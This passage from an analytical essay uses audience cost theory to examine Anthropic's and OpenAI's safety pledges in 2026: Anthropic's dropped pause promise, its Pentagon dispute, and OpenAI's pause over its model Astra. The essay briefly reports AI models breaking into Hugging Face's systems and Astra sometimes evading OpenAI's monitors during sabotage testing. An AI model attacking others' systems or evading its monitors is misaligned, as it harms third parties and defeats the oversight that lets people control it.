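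Habryka thinks the pledge did harm because people believed it. Some people he spoke to wanted the United States to build powerful AI before China did. When he warned them that China would steal the models, they replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. If his account is right, people relied on a pledge that didn't bind Anthropic, which is the opposite problem to a house-buyer's bet that binds the buyer but that the seller never hears about.

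Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first. They thought the promise had given Anthropic a reason not to release a model without adequate safeguards, because doing so would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They became more positive partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They thought admitting that it wouldn't was better than keeping the promise and then using the escape clause. But they say Anthropic had given the impression that the promise was binding, and that some people now trust its commitments less. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

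A measurable penalty to Anthropic for weakening its promises is hard to find. Researchers and commentators who follow safety policies closely were upset, but most of them control little that Anthropic needs. Customers who cared about such promises had few better alternatives, since the other leading American developers had weakened theirs too, and the Future of Life Institute's graders still ranked Anthropic first.

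Investors' reaction is even harder to measure. Anthropic's shares were not listed in February, so there was no public share price to fall. After its first day of trading in November, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. That is hard to reconcile with a ruinous penalty, but nobody could detect a loss of 1 per cent, or about $17.5 billion, without knowing what the company would have been worth if it had kept the promise.

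Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a model. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company put off the first stage of training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

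The delay shows that a company can slow down without having promised to. It is consistent with Karnofsky's view that Anthropic could judge each case on its merits, but it was much shorter than the pause he had feared. The delay was also a sunk cost in Fearon's terms. It made Amodei's call for laws to control the pace of AI development more credible, which may have been another reason for it.

### Limits on military use

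Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon arose during negotiations over a $200 million contract, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Anthropic would not let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), and rejected any limits set by a private contractor.

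Anthropic refused to give way, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that the Pentagon wanted to stop all military suppliers from contracting with the company. Some people feared that the industry would shun Anthropic and that it would lose customers outside defence. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move.

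Audience cost theory is usually about people who punish a leader for breaking his word, but here a powerful customer punished a company for keeping to its limits. The threat of such punishment raises g, the gain from breaking the commitment, in the condition c ≥ g. Suppose that by giving way Anthropic would have gained $200 million from the contract and avoided a 50 per cent chance of losing $2 billion in other business. The threat would then have raised g from $200 million to $1.2 billion.

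Anthropic sued in March, and the courts limited the punishment without ending it:

- On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the designation.
- On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).
- On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic. She called the designation "unlawful retaliation", as Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her finding that the government could not impose sweeping penalties mainly because Anthropic had criticised its views.
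- In early September a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

Lin ruled for Anthropic in its main case, but the ruling did not oblige the Pentagon to buy anything from the company. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the department had completed about two thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology by June.

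Several explanations fit Anthropic's refusal. Its leaders may have thought the two uses were wrong, regardless of what anyone else would have done. They may have feared that employees would leave, or found the Pentagon's threat less frightening because they expected the courts to protect the company. The timing may also have mattered. Anthropic had just dropped its promise to pause, and giving up two more commitments in the same week might have convinced people that none of its commitments meant anything.

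If the company was weighing consequences at all, its refusal suggests that it expected giving way to be worse for it than holding out. The refusal doesn't show whether customers, employees or its leaders' own consciences would have made giving way worse.

Within days, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause and defended its two military limits, which were easier to keep in some respects. It could meet the limits by refusing a contract, whereas it doubted that it could build the safeguards needed to avoid a pause. A breach of the limits would also have been easier to recognise, because the contract either contained them or didn't, and the dispute was already public. To show that Anthropic had broken its promise to pause, outsiders would have had to prove that a model was more dangerous than the company said.

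### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous capabilities into two grades, High and Critical. A model has Critical hacking ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI had not yet decided which safeguards such a model would need, and it was to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

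The April 2025 version also added a clause allowing OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to rigorously confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

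These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's 2024 escape clause, which required only that a competitor be about to pass a threshold. Outsiders would also have learned from the announcement that OpenAI was lowering its standards. Even so, Fortune (2025) reported that the update divided experts. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and noted that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

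### The pause of August 2026

After some of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company found that a different model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Stopped some research work at once, and paused certain training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
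| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause, and said that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI had strong reasons not to slow down. It was expected to go public, and days earlier Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security standards had caused great cost and delay to its research. Its new monitoring system alone used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

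OpenAI gave both Astra and the break-in as reasons for slowing down, so it's hard to tell how much the framework mattered. On 18 August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, described the two-week pause as following the break-in and said its purpose was to make the company's training systems more secure. A company might well prefer people to think it slowed down to keep a promise rather than to respond to a break-in.

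The break-in alone could explain the two-week pause. Even without a pledge, a company whose models had just attacked another business would have reason to stop and fix its security, to avoid a second attack and the lawsuits that might follow.

The framework better explains the stricter rules on Astra, which had taken no part in the break-in. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI concluded only the night before that it could not rule out Critical ability. OpenAI then announced the new rules and cited the framework as its guide. It also began to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools, which it had not required before.

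Either explanation could account for the delay to the largest training run. The run was for future versions of Astra, but OpenAI delayed it while raising the security standards for all such training, and both the break-in and the evidence about Astra were reasons to raise them.

### Whether OpenAI kept its word

On a strict reading of the framework, OpenAI should have halted Astra's development until it had specified safeguards for Critical models. Instead, it paused only the work that fell short of its new security rules and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls.

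A looser reading is more favourable to OpenAI. The halt was to last only until the company had specified adequate safeguards, so work could arguably resume as soon as it met the new rules. On this reading, the promise required very little once OpenAI had written the rules, and OpenAI also judged whether they were adequate.

OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The April 2025 version gave outsiders no standard for Critical models that they could use to check OpenAI's decision to release Astra.

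OpenAI did publish some evidence of weaknesses in its safeguards. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage, but also that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. An outside judge might have made the same decision about the release, but the framework left that decision to OpenAI's leaders.

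OpenAI accepted the delay, and none of its announcements about Astra in August or early September relied on the exception it had written about competitors. Before the release, though, it would have had trouble meeting the exception's conditions, which required it to confirm that a competitor had a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. Axios notes that the company had recently lost its head of safety systems and several other senior people who had worked on safety or ethics. If Freedman is right, employees were an audience whose reaction mattered. But he was speculating, and the departures don't show why those people left or what would have kept their colleagues.

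There is also some doubt about how well OpenAI's staff could enforce the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the *Financial Times* reported the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. If the report was correct, the company had broken up the group best placed to insist on the framework just before it was needed.

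Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't believe any leading developer would slow down significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI's pause doesn't clearly prove him wrong, because it was short and had another likely cause. OpenAI later moved closer to his position on acting alone. At the end of November, hours after Amodei set out his legislative proposals, OpenAI called for common safety standards that would keep cautious developers from falling behind, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI cited its August pause as a costly choice it had made without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards.

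### Comparing the cases

| | Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic's military limits | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of keeping it | A pause that might have lasted years | A $200 million contract, and retaliation | Weeks of delay and extra computing |
| When the company had to choose | Before the promise required a pause | While the Pentagon was threatening it | After a warning about Astra and an accident |
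| Could outsiders recognise a breach? | With difficulty | Fairly easily | With difficulty |
| What the company did | Withdrew the promise | Kept the limits | Kept the promise at least in part |

Anthropic withdrew the commitment that might have been the most burdensome to keep, as the condition c ≥ g would lead one to expect. But it kept the military limits despite considerable losses, so the burden of keeping a commitment can't be the whole explanation without some estimate of what Anthropic would have lost by breaking those limits. The clarity of the commitment may also have mattered. Three cases are too few to separate these influences.

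We also don't know what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that OpenAI's framework binds it, and that if so, the company would pause in 80 per cent of cases like this one. After a serious accident, it might pause 60 per cent of the time even if the framework did not bind it. A pause should then raise the probability that the framework binds OpenAI from 50 to only 57 per cent. If there had been no accident and an unbound company would have paused only 10 per cent of the time, the same pause would have raised the probability to 89 per cent.

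The pledges still in place when a test comes may also be unusually easy to keep. A company that expects a promise to become too hard to keep can withdraw it early, as Anthropic did, and the promises that remain will make companies look more reliable than they are. The same selection effect made it hard to find leaders who had suffered for an empty threat.

The three cases are also not independent, since two involve the same company in the same week, and the companies watch each other. OpenAI gained a customer when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic announced its delay three months after OpenAI disclosed a pause, so it could be more confident that it would not be slowing down alone.

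A better test would compare developers that had promised to pause with developers that had not, after all of them discovered similar dangers at about the same time. This comparison is becoming harder to make because the leading American developers have been weakening their promises together.
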